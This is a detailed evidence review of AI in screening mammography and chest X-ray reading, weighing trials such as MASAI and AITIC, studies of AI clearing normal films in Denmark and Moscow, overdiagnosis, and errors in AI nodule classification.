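The best live evidence for replacing the second reader with AI comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists and an AI all read the same mammograms, and disagreements went to a human consensus meeting. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%). In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled studies of this arrangement, most of them retrospective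 simulations, and reported that it found 2% fewer cancers (interval 8% fewer to 5% more). They warn that replacing the second reader may simply move work to arbitration.

### One reader for most women

Unlike these studies, MASAI was a randomised trial and removed human readings. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

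The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to Sossavi and colleagues, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists also saw the AI's marks on mammograms scoring 8 or more. If a tenth of mammograms score 10, this takes 45% fewer readings than having two radiologists read every mammogram. The actual reduction was 44.2%. The time saving could be smaller if the remaining readings took longer.

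Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, a 29% increase with a confidence interval of 9% to 51%. An increase in detection has less value if the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone, which is why the trial's primary outcome was interval cancers. These were the results after two years:

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
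| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the trial did not demonstrate that AI caused the reduction. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The p-value was 0.41, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 41% of the time if AI had no effect. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless states that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening.

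MASAI did demonstrate non-inferiority. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher in the AI group, and the confidence interval's upper limit of 18% fell just inside that margin. The observed 12% difference amounts to about 11 fewer interval cancers in the AI group, roughly 82 compared with 93, among some 53,000 women in each group. At these rates, the trial would have needed more than five times as many women to show a real reduction.

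The claim about aggressive cancers is weaker still. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers and the control group had 89. The counts were 38 and 48 for tumours larger than 2 cm or otherwise more advanced, and 43 and 59 for types other than luminal A, the type with the best outlook. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive. All three counts were lower in the AI group, but the categories overlap, so the comparisons are not independent, and none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance.

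The higher sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The recall rate hardly differed between the groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women screened with AI and 2.0% of those screened without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

MASAI is strong evidence that a programme can drop the second reader for most women if it also gives radiologists AI help with the more suspicious mammograms. The trial introduced both changes together, so it can't show how either would perform alone. It also tested only one AI product, in one country.

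### Counting low-risk mammograms as normal

Eisemann and colleagues used the PRAIM data to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the study itself, and recalls would have been 15% lower. They rightly call the scenario "fictitious", since two radiologists had read every one of those mammograms.

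Those radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms tagged normal, or one in about 5,800. The true number is higher, because the study has not yet reported interval cancers. The tag itself may also have led radiologists to miss some. They found 20 cancers in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000 tagged mammograms) and 25 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). These counts are small, and different radiologists did the reading, so the tag may not explain the difference. If the tag did make radiologists less careful, the 20 cancers in the AI group understate how many cancers clearing would miss.

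AITIC, the paired Spanish study of 31,301 women that OncoDaily covers, is the trial that comes closest to testing clearing. It ran at a hospital in Córdoba from March 2022 to January 2024. Under the AI strategy, mammograms that the software classed as low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The plan in the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, was to read only mammograms scoring above 7 out of 10. The trial excluded women with breast implants or symptoms.

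| | Standard double reading | AI strategy | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 100% | 36.4% | −63.6% |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% (6.6% to 24.4%) |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) |

The investigators had predicted that the AI strategy would be non-inferior on both detection and recall, but the trial showed this only for detection. Allegretto (2026), in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, writes that the recall rate achieved non-inferiority, but the trial's abstract reports that it did not. The AI strategy led to about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, which is in line with ordinary reading at this hospital, where about one recall in eight led to a cancer diagnosis. Some programmes would accept the extra recalls, but a hospital short of radiologists may also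 be short of people to do the follow-up tests.

The results also depended on the type of image. Among the roughly 17,300 women who had ordinary digital mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. The other 14,000 or so had tomosynthesis, which builds up a picture of the breast in thin layers. Their detection and recall rates changed little, but the amount of reading still fell by 65.5%.

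The number of cancers among the low-risk mammograms is unclear. The available count comes from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software. Its *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. Ten of the 11 had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, so they were probably subtle. These counts do not fit the detection rates. Missing 43 fewer cancers should mean finding 43 more, but the rise from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 is only about 31 more. ScreenPoint Medical does not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the 11 are the cancers on low-risk mammograms, and that radiologists using AI missed about a dozen others among the mammograms they read.

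If all 11 cancers were on low-risk mammograms, that group contained about one known cancer per 1,800 mammograms. Clearing the group would then have missed 5% to 6% of the roughly 197 cancers that standard reading found. Clearing the same number of mammograms at random would have missed about 125.

The low-risk group may contain further cancers that the standard readers also missed. These would be found only as interval cancers or at a later screen, and the trial's primary outcomes were workload, detection and recall. The registry lists a Córdoba research institute as the sponsor and classes the funding as "Other" rather than industry. ScreenPoint Medical, which supplied the software, has an interest in the result. The company states that its certificates do not cover autonomous use.

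A more basic limitation is that every woman in AITIC also had standard double reading. Two radiologists still read the mammograms that the AI strategy classified as normal, and if they found a cancer, the woman went for treatment. The 63.6% cut is therefore the reduction in reading that the AI strategy would have achieved on its own. The hospital's actual workload went up because it ran both strategies.

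The double reading let the researchers see which cancers each strategy found in the same woman. It also protected the women, because nobody went home with a cancer that only a radiologist would have caught. The trial therefore cannot show how much later such cancers would have been found under the AI strategy alone, or how much worse they would have been by then. Researchers also cannot use later follow-up to compare interval cancer rates, as MASAI did, because no group of women had only the AI strategy.

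### From one reader to none

MASAI and AITIC used AI scores in similar ways, but they should be judged separately. Even if one radiologist does as well as two on low-scoring mammograms, it doesn't follow that the last radiologist can be removed too. A second reader adds only the cancers that the first one missed, while removing the only reader loses every cancer that person would have found.

Norwegian data allow a rough estimate of the difference. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports how an AI system scored 1,254 cancers. Radiologists had found 949 of them at screening, and the other 305 were interval cancers. The table adds up the results to show which cancers would go unread if a programme cleared every mammogram up to a given score.

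| Scores cleared | Share of cancer-free mammograms cleared | Screen-detected cancers cleared | Interval cancers cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3 (0.3%) | 23 (8%) |
| 1 to 4 | 50% | 9 (0.9%) | 61 (20%) |
| 1 to 7 | 73% | 26 (2.7%) | 109 (36%) |
| 1 to 9 | 91% | 69 (7.3%) | 183 (60%) |

MASAI used one radiologist for scores of 1 to 9. In the Norwegian data, 69 screen-detected cancers had scores in that range, and 21 of them had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. A single radiologist would have missed about half of those 21, or 10 or 11 cancers out of 949. With no radiologist, all 69 would have been missed. If the scores are comparable between the two countries, removing the last reader from these mammograms would therefore lead to between five and six times as many additional missed cancers as removing the second.

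Clearing misses fewer cancers at a lower cut-off. If AI cleared only exams scoring 1 to 7, the range AITIC planned to clear, it would miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that another Norwegian study, of tomosynthesis, found AI could cut reading by about 70% while also missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

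Radiologists had missed the interval cancers in the last column, so clearing those mammograms by AI would not have changed the outcome. But these cancers show that a low score is weak reassurance that no cancer will be diagnosed in the next two years. Newer software may not help much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%.

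In AITIC, the AI strategy found more cancers even though most mammograms went unread, because radiologists had AI support on the mammograms they still read. Clearing itself cannot find a cancer, and a hospital could provide AI support without clearing any mammograms. If radiologists had used AI on the suspicious mammograms and also read the low-risk ones, they might have found up to 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.3. A decision about clearing should therefore compare it with AI-supported reading of every mammogram, which detects more cancers.

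Simulations in which radiologists read the remaining scans without AI support show directly how many cancers are missed when AI clears scans. In one from Malmö that Sossavi and colleagues include, AI cleared about half of 14,772 tomosynthesis scans and two radiologists read the rest. Detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000 scans, or about six fewer cancers in total, while recalls fell from 3.6% to 2.8%.

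The case for letting AI clear mammograms depends on what else radiologists could do with the time. In AITIC, double reading of the low-risk group took about 39,800 readings and found at most 11 cancers that the AI strategy missed, or one for every 3,600 readings. Double reading of all the women found one cancer for every 320 readings. A programme too short of staff to screen everyone on time could well save more lives by using those hours elsewhere. A programme with enough radiologists has much less reason to clear mammograms, and could keep one reader for them, as in MASAI.

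### Whether the extra cancers matter

Several of these studies report higher cancer detection as a benefit, but part of the increase could be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the woman's life. A woman with such a cancer has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, without benefit. Pathologists cannot identify an overdiagnosed cancer under the microscope, so researchers have to infer the number from total cancer counts.

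Overdiagnosis is suspected mainly in ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct. Some cases become invasive, but many probably never do. In PRAIM, AI-supported reading found one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The DCIS rate rose by 68%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancer rose by 8%, an increase that could be due to chance. In AITIC, the AI strategy found 35% more in-situ cancers and 10% more invasive ones, and a larger share of the invasive cancers were grade I, the slowest-growing kind. Overdiagnosis would produce roughly this pattern, but earlier detection of dangerous cancers would look much the same at first.

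By contrast, seven of the 11 extra cancers in GEMINI were invasive, all of them grade 2 or 3, and three of the four DCIS cases were high grade. This is encouraging, but 11 cancers are too few for a firm conclusion.

The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers detected in the MASAI trial suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The fact that they were invasive does support benefit. Their small size and lack of spread are much weaker evidence, because a cancer that would never have caused harm would also tend to be small and stay out of the lymph nodes.

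In MASAI, screen-detected and interval cancers totaled about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group, although random assignment should have given the groups nearly the same number of true cancers. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more per 1,000 at screening, but only 0.2 fewer turned up later as interval cancers. The remaining 1.2 are still unexplained. Apart from chance, they are either cancers still undetected in the control group that will be found at a later screen, or cancers that would never have caused harm.

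Higher sensitivity does not help to decide between these, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection. With the same number of interval cancers as the control group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of about 78%, compared with 74%. Gommers and colleagues found no increase in sensitivity for in-situ cancer, but this does not rule out overdiagnosis of DCIS. Only about 11 of the interval cancers in the whole trial were not invasive, so sensitivity for in-situ cancer was bound to be high in both groups, however many extra cases AI found.

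Some of the additional DCIS is probably overdiagnosis, but overdiagnosis seems unlikely to explain the whole increase in MASAI because many of the extra cancers were invasive. The next screening round should help show whether AI mostly found dangerous cancers early or mostly found harmless ones. If it found dangerous cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at that screen than the control group, by something approaching 1.2 per 1,000 women, whereas if the extra cancers were mostly harmless, the two groups should have similar numbers.

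How dangerous the detected cancers are matters more for clearing than for any other use of AI. In AITIC, the AI strategy missed some cancers but still had a higher overall detection rate. That is an improvement only if the extra cancers it found are as dangerous as the ones it missed, and a harmless DCIS and a fast-growing invasive tumour count equally towards the detection rate.

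## Tests of AI reporting normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are harder to clear than screening mammograms, partly because the AI has to rule out dozens of problems instead of one disease, and some are rare in its training data. Hospital patients are also much sicker than women attending screening. Many have drains, feeding tubes, pacemakers or catheters, which can hide disease, sit in the wrong place or cause the AI to misread the image. *Limitations of using artificial intelligence services to analyze chest x-ray imaging* (Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy) reviewed 155 disagreements between AI and radiologists' reports in Moscow. In some, the AI had mistaken the shadow of a catheter for a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

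The AI's misses are also harder to detect than in breast screening, where programmes count interval cancers. Chest X-rays have no routine equivalent. If AI clears the film of someone with early pneumonia, that person may recover without treatment or go to another hospital a week later, and nobody connects the illness with the film. Researchers mostly rely on the original report or on experts who reread the films, and those experts can find only what is visible on them.

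### Two studies in Danish hospitals

Louis Plesner, a radiologist in Copenhagen, and colleagues ran two of the more careful tests, both on past films from four Danish hospitals. The 2023 study tested ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that reports a film as normal only when its confidence is very high and leaves the rest to a radiologist. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, two thoracic radiologists reread the films and a third settled disagreements. The radiologists judged 1,100 of the 1,529 films abnormal.

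Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* says that ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal films, while the original radiology reports identified 72.3%. This comparison overstates ChestLink's advantage. ChestLink flagged about 91% of all films for a radiologist to read, including 72% of the normal ones, and a program that flagged every film would have scored 100%. Most of the gap also involved less serious findings. ChestLink flagged roughly 295 more abnormal films than the reports did, but films with critical abnormalities accounted for only about 39 of that difference.

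ChestLink correctly cleared 7.8% of films, according to HealthITAnalytics' *AI Could Safely Automate Some X-ray Interpretation*. Medical Xpress (2023) gives 11.6% for outpatients, who are more likely to have a normal film. In total, ChestLink cleared about 130 films, 10 of them abnormal. A random selection of 130 would have included about 94 abnormal films, so the software sorted the films well. But one in 13 cleared films was still abnormal, because most of the films in the test were abnormal.

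Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, then tested a commercial program at three thresholds on films from 1,961 patients. Of these films, 1,231 were "remarkable", meaning they showed something worth reporting. The first two columns below come from AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, and the other two are calculated from the number of films.

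| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Share of all films correctly cleared | Remarkable films cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 9% | About 1 |
| 99% | 47.1% | 18% | About 12 |
| 98% | 52.7% | 20% | About 25 |

The last step, lowering sensitivity from 99% to 98%, is a poor tradeoff. The AI clears about 41 more unremarkable films and 12 more remarkable ones, so nearly a quarter of the added films should have gone to a radiologist. In the step from 99.9% to 99%, about one in 16 of the added films should have.

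This program cleared 47% of the unremarkable films, while ChestLink had cleared 28% of the normal ones at almost the same sensitivity. The newer result may reflect better software, but "unremarkable" may also be a looser standard than "normal".

### How serious the misses were

Plesner and colleagues also compared the severity of the errors. They set the AI's threshold so that it missed as many remarkable films as the radiology reports had, about 158, and a thoracic radiologist graded the misses. According to ConsultantLive, 17.1% of the AI's misses were critical and 32.3% were clinically significant, or 27 and 51 films. The percentages in HCPLive imply about 14 critical and 44 clinically significant misses for the radiologists. The AI made about twice as many critical errors, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), but the difference in clinically significant errors could easily be chance.

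Plesner's explanation is that radiologists interpret a film in light of the patient's condition and the AI does not. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever looks harder for pneumonia, and may leave a healed fracture out of the report because it doesn't matter.

This comparison was at 87% sensitivity, though, and no department would clear films at that level. According to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*, the AI's critical misses fell to the radiologists' level at 95.4% sensitivity, and all three settings in the table are above that. So the severity result doesn't rule out using AI to clear films. It does mean that an AI with the same sensitivity as a radiologist is less safe than the radiologist, and that studies should grade misses by severity as well as count them.

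### Why the cleared share runs from under 10% to almost 100%

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies in a rapid evidence assessment, a faster and less exhaustive kind of systematic review. Sensitivity was 97.8% (confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). Specificity was 94.8%, but with a much wider interval (53.0% to 99.7%). The share of films that AI cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%.

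Much of that range is arithmetic. If $p$ is the share of films that are abnormal, then

$$\text{share cleared}=(1-p)\times\text{specificity}+p\times(1-\text{sensitivity})$$

A program with 98% sensitivity and 70% specificity would clear 69% of films if 1.5% of them were abnormal, but 21% if 72% of them were abnormal. The table applies the same reasoning to seven of the studies, using the counts in the review. Vasilev and colleagues worked out most of those counts from published accuracy figures, so they are approximate.

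| Setting | Films abnormal | Normal films cleared | All films cleared | Abnormal films among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites, India | 0.3% | Nearly 100% | 99.8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 72.5% | 71.5% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Health checks, South Korea | 11% | 47.9% | 42.9% | 1 in 140 |
| Hospital patients, Netherlands | 13% | 60.0% | 53.0% | 1 in 49 |
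| Hospital patients, Singapore | 61% | 69.1% | 28.6% | 1 in 20 |
| Hospital patients, Denmark (2023) | 72% | 28.0% | 8.5% | 1 in 13 |
| Hospital and GP patients, UK | 85% | 98.3% | 15.0% | 1 in 45 |

The Indian program cleared almost all films, including a third of the abnormal ones. Its clearances look safe only because abnormal films were so rare. The British program cleared nearly every normal film, but these made up only 15% of the total.

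The review's figure of 28.0% for the 2023 Danish study is the share of normal films cleared. ChestLink cleared 8.5% of all films, including 10 by mistake, so the range should start at 8.5%, not 15.0%. The review's "weighted average" of 42.3% appears to be the plain average of its 12 datasets. Weighting by the number of films gives about 77%, because two of the largest studies involved people with very little disease. Neither average would help a hospital predict how much reading it would save.

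Case mix doesn't fully explain the differences between these results. The Danish and British films were both mostly abnormal, yet one program cleared 28% of the normal films and the other 98%. The studies also differed in their software, thresholds and reference standards. In the 2023 Danish study, the original reports missed about 300 of the 1,100 abnormal films. If Plesner and colleagues had used those reports as the reference standard, most of ChestLink's flags on those films would have counted as false alarms. Using routine reports as the standard can therefore make an AI look too cautious. It also leaves out abnormalities that both the AI and the report missed, as in the mammography studies that counted only cancers found at screening.

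Comparisons with radiologists have a related problem. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that AI generally performed better, and cite an American study in which the AI's sensitivity was 98% and the radiologists' was 48%. But the AI's specificity was 38%, compared with 96% for the radiologists. They had very different operating points, so the AI's higher sensitivity is not evidence that it was the better reader.

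The review rates the certainty of its evidence as low but also concludes that AI is ready for clinical use. Several of the researchers who wrote it also ran the largest study with supposedly near-perfect accuracy, which the review rates as having a low risk of bias.

### Half a million films in Moscow

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues, 2025) describes how three AI products sorted 575,549 chest films from preventive check-ups in Moscow between May and September 2024. The researchers had set the products for maximum sensitivity. Any film that wasn't completely normal was supposed to go to a radiologist, even if it showed only age-related changes or the after-effects of surgery. The AI classed 54.8% of the films as normal.

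Experts later found 411 abnormal films among the 315,491 that the AI had classed as normal, and 290 of the abnormalities were clinically significant. The published error rate of 0.05% is those 290 as a share of all the films in the study. As a share of the films the AI classed as normal, the rate is 0.09%, or about one in 1,090. This is a good result if the experts found most of the AI's misses, though a low rate is easier to achieve among people having routine check-ups than among hospital patients.

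The review's figure of 100% specificity for this study is not credible. It would require every film that the AI did not clear to be truly abnormal, meaning that 45% of people at a routine check-up had an abnormal chest X-ray. *Frequency of abnormal findings on chest radiographs*, by Vasilev, Pestrenin and colleagues, put the share at 16.7% in mass screening. At that rate, specificity would have been about 66%. The review also cites an earlier test in which AI tuned to 100% sensitivity had a specificity of 77.4%. The error does not affect the clearance rate of 54.8%, but it probably makes the review's pooled specificity too high.

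Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025) re-examined the 411 misses using the patients' records in *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*. Of the 290 significant misses, 188 were infiltrates or consolidation, cloudy areas of lung that often mean pneumonia, and 78 were small opacities, which can be tumours or tuberculosis. Most of the opacities were under 10 mm across, but not all the misses were subtle. One 28-year-old had a fever, a productive cough and crackles at the base of the right lung. The AI found nothing on the X-ray, which showed a shadow 103 mm across in the same area.

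In 198 of the 290 cases, the patient's history or earlier scans included information that might have prevented the error. Among the patients with missed infiltrates, 161 had signs of an acute chest infection, so a doctor should have sent them for a diagnostic X-ray instead of a preventive one. Another 19 were having follow-up X-rays during or after treatment, and in nine of those cases the AI had correctly marked the infiltrate on the first X-ray. A simple rule that excluded patients with symptoms or a recent abnormal X-ray from the group the AI could clear could have prevented more than half of the significant misses without any improvement in image analysis.

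Adding a second AI helped less. In *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results*, Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) ran each of the 411 missed films through a different product from the one that had missed it. The second product caught 130 of them, including 74 of the 290 significant abnormalities. One product made all 130 catches, about 36% of the 358 films it received. The other missed all 53 of its films. The team estimates that double reading by AI could also reduce the benefit of sorting by 15% to 20%, because the second program flags some normal films that the first would have cleared.

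In this experiment, run in October 2024, three-quarters of clinically significant errors remained when two AI products worked in parallel. The rapid evidence assessment, which shares several authors with the experiment, predicts that this arrangement would "completely mitigate clinically significant errors".

### Whether anyone still read the cleared films

In Moscow, radiologists probably still read the X-rays that the AI cleared. Bazhin and colleagues state that radiologists had reported the films in their follow-up study and that the AI's output did not affect care. The original study ends with a call for new rules to make autonomous use lawful. Its saving in reading work, and the 43.7% cut in costs that the review cites, therefore look like estimates of what autonomous clearing would achieve.

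The Singapore study prospectively tested AI on 20,944 films. The AI results were available an average of 819 minutes, or nearly 14 hours, before a radiologist approved the report. This gap shows how long films were waiting, but a radiologist still approved the reports. The study of visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates followed software already in use, and it also relied on human readings to measure accuracy.

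AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* previews a much larger UK comparison for ChestLink. Sonam Vadera, a medical student in Birmingham, and colleagues compared ChestLink's output with 82,761 clinical reports from inpatients and outpatients, which language software had sorted into categories. A comparison of that size can detect disagreements too rare to find in the 1,529 Danish films. But it measures agreement with routine reports, so it doesn't detect abnormalities that both ChestLink and the original reader missed, and the language software may misread some of the reports.

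None of these studies shows what happened to patients when AI cleared their films and no radiologist reviewed them. After the 2023 study, the Danish researchers proposed a larger prospective trial in which radiologists would still review the cleared films, as they did in AITIC.

### The argument at RSNA 2025

In December 2025, two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated autonomous chest X-ray reading at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Saurabh Jha argued that a chest X-ray is a data point like a white blood cell count, which no pathologist rechecks by hand. For portable bedside films, he wanted AI to report only where the tubes and lines are, whether the lung is better or worse aerated, and whether there is a pneumothorax.

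Jha's argument makes most sense for intensive-care patients who have frequent X-rays and whose doctors already know the diagnosis. It makes much less sense for a GP's patient with a cough, whose X-ray may show the first sign of cancer. The comparison with a blood count also fails. A laboratory counts white cells the same way whether or not the patient has a fever, but in the Moscow evidence, knowing the symptoms and earlier scans could have changed the reading in two-thirds of the significant misses.

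The clearing studies also offer little support for autonomous reading of portable films. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used the same algorithm as the 2023 Danish study. They had to exclude anteroposterior films, the usual kind for patients too ill to stand, because the algorithm's regulatory clearance did not cover them. The Danish study used only posteroanterior films, for which patients normally stand. Audience members in the debate pointed out that training AI to recognise every tube and device, its correct position and its possible faults would be an enormous task.

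Warren Gefter argued that current AI is not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to interpret chest X-rays on its own, and that nobody can yet reliably detect drift in real time. Some of his examples, such as a report of a hip replacement on a chest X-ray, concern programs that write draft reports. A program that only issues a standard normal report cannot add a false finding like this, but it can miss a tumour.

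Gefter also made an exception for identifying films that are normal or show no disease needing action, and said AI was already being used autonomously for this task. The two sides therefore disagreed less about letting AI clear films than the debate's title suggests. His exception is reasonable for people at low risk, but the 2023 Danish results, in which one in 13 cleared films was abnormal, are a reason not to extend it to hospital patients.

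Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford, whom the organisers asked to judge the debate, sided with neither speaker. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, she says autonomy requires no hallucinations, consistent findings and a clear legal framework. The need for consistency applies to clearing too, as the two Moscow products showed when they reread each other's misses. But perfect accuracy is a poor test for clearing, because radiologists don't meet it either. In the 2024 Danish study, radiologists' reports missed about 14 critical abnormalities in 1,231 remarkable films. A department needs to know whether clearing would cause more serious misses than its radiologists already make.

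In an informal poll by the meeting's newspaper, 68.4% of respondents agreed with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. A show of opinion in the room suggested that wide-ranging autonomous reading could be 20 years away. Both polls were about autonomous interpretation of chest X-rays in general, so they are weak evidence of how much support there is for letting AI clear normal films from healthy outpatients.

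## How AI gives a first classification of abnormalities

In preliminary classification, the AI proposes a first diagnosis for scans it has not cleared, and the radiologist then decides. The AI can make many more kinds of error here than when it only separates normal scans from abnormal ones. In a draft report, it can miss a tumour, invent one, put it in the wrong lung, get its size wrong or compare it with an earlier scan that doesn't exist.

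### From a mark on the image to a full report

The simplest output is a mark on the image. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) studied two mammography programs in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*. Lunit's INSIGHT MMG gives each breast a score from 0 to 100% and shades the suspicious area if the score is at least 10%. The other program, from the Norwegian Computing Center, draws a green, yellow, orange or red square on each view. A mark shows the radiologist where to look but not whether the spot is a cyst, a scar or a cancer.

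Naming a finding, for example as "pneumothorax" or "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), lets a department handle each type of finding differently. A large pneumothorax may need treatment within minutes, while an old rib fracture usually needs none.

A malignancy score estimates how likely a lesion is to be cancer. Standard categories also link a finding to a recommended action. Radiologists use BI-RADS for breast imaging and Lung-RADS for lung cancer screening with CT. In BI-RADS, category 2 is benign, category 3 usually means a repeat examination after a few months, and categories 4 and 5 usually mean a biopsy. In Lung-RADS, the category of a solid nodule on a first screening scan depends mainly on its size. The next scan is normally in a year for a 5 mm nodule, in six months for a 6 mm nodule and in three months for an 8 mm nodule. An AI that finds the right nodule but measures it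 2 mm too large can therefore change the patient's care.

The most ambitious output is a full draft report written by a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. A draft covers the whole image, including organs that look normal, so the radiologist has to check many more statements than with a single mark.

### An example with 1,000 nodules

In this invented example, an AI classifies 1,000 lung nodules, of which 50 are malignant. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%.

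| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label "suspicious" | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| AI label "benign" | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The AI misses 5 cancers, and only 45 of its 235 "suspicious" labels, or 19%, are right.

The 190 people whose benign nodules were labelled suspicious may need another scan or a biopsy, while the five with missed cancers may lose their best chance of a cure. If the department lowers the threshold so that sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity falls to 70%, the AI misses 2 cancers instead of 5, but it wrongly labels 285 benign nodules as suspicious instead of 190. That is about 32 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The change may be worthwhile if a false alarm leads to one more CT, but much less so if it leads to a needle biopsy through the chest wall.

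With a probability for each nodule, a department can apply this reasoning case by case. If missing a cancer is $C$ times as bad as following up a benign nodule, the best rule is to follow up whenever the probability of cancer $p$ satisfies

$$p>\frac{1}{1+C}$$

With $C=32$, the cut-off is about 3%. The rule works only if the AI is calibrated, meaning about 3% of the nodules it scores at 3% are malignant.

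Calibration can easily fail when a product moves from a test set to a clinic where cancer is rarer. If half the nodules in the test set were malignant, 82% of the "suspicious" labels would be correct in the test set, compared with 19% in the clinic. Probabilities fitted to that test set would then be far too high for the clinic's patients.

A program that names many findings needs a table like this for each one, because an average doesn't show how much the results differ between findings. *CXR-LLaVA* (Lee, Youn and colleagues, 2025) tested an early vision-language model on 3,000 hospital chest X-rays. The model's average sensitivity across six findings was 80%, but it detected only 35% of pneumothoraces. Its accuracy for pneumothorax was still 89%, because most patients didn't have one. In the same comparison, Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision missed every pneumothorax but had 97% accuracy for that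 finding.

These models are old, but the problem with the measure remains. The team also excluded cases where a report did not mention the finding, so a draft that left out a pneumothorax may not have counted as a miss.

### Finding a nodule and describing it correctly

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared a commercial tool's output with radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive CT scans. The two agreed fully on 104 scans (16.0%). On 206 scans, they differed only about nodules or details that would not affect care. On the other 340 (52.3%), they disagreed about a nodule that could change the patient's follow-up.

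| Disagreement about an important nodule | Scans | Share of all 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it was there | 180 | 28% |
| Size | 70 | 11% |
| Which lobe of the lung | 50 | 8% |
| Type, such as solid or part-solid | 40 | 6% |

If the only test were whether a scan contained a nodule, most of the last 160 scans could have counted as successes. A thoracic radiologist reviewed the 546 scans with any discrepancy and agreed with the original report in all but two.

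This is a poor result for the tool, but 16.0% is not its accuracy, because full agreement required the same number, size and location for every nodule. Two radiologists might often disagree by that standard too. The radiologist who settled the discrepancies could see which answer came from the AI, so he may have favoured his colleagues. The original radiologists had also seen the AI's output when they wrote their reports, although this should have increased agreement.

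The 52.3% figure probably overstates the number of serious errors. Important nodules were generally defined as those of 6 mm or more, but two of the published examples of missed "actionable" nodules measured 2 mm and 4 mm. The published counts also do not separate missed nodules from false alarms. The study covers one product, and it mainly shows that radiologists at this hospital could not have copied the labels into their reports without checking them.

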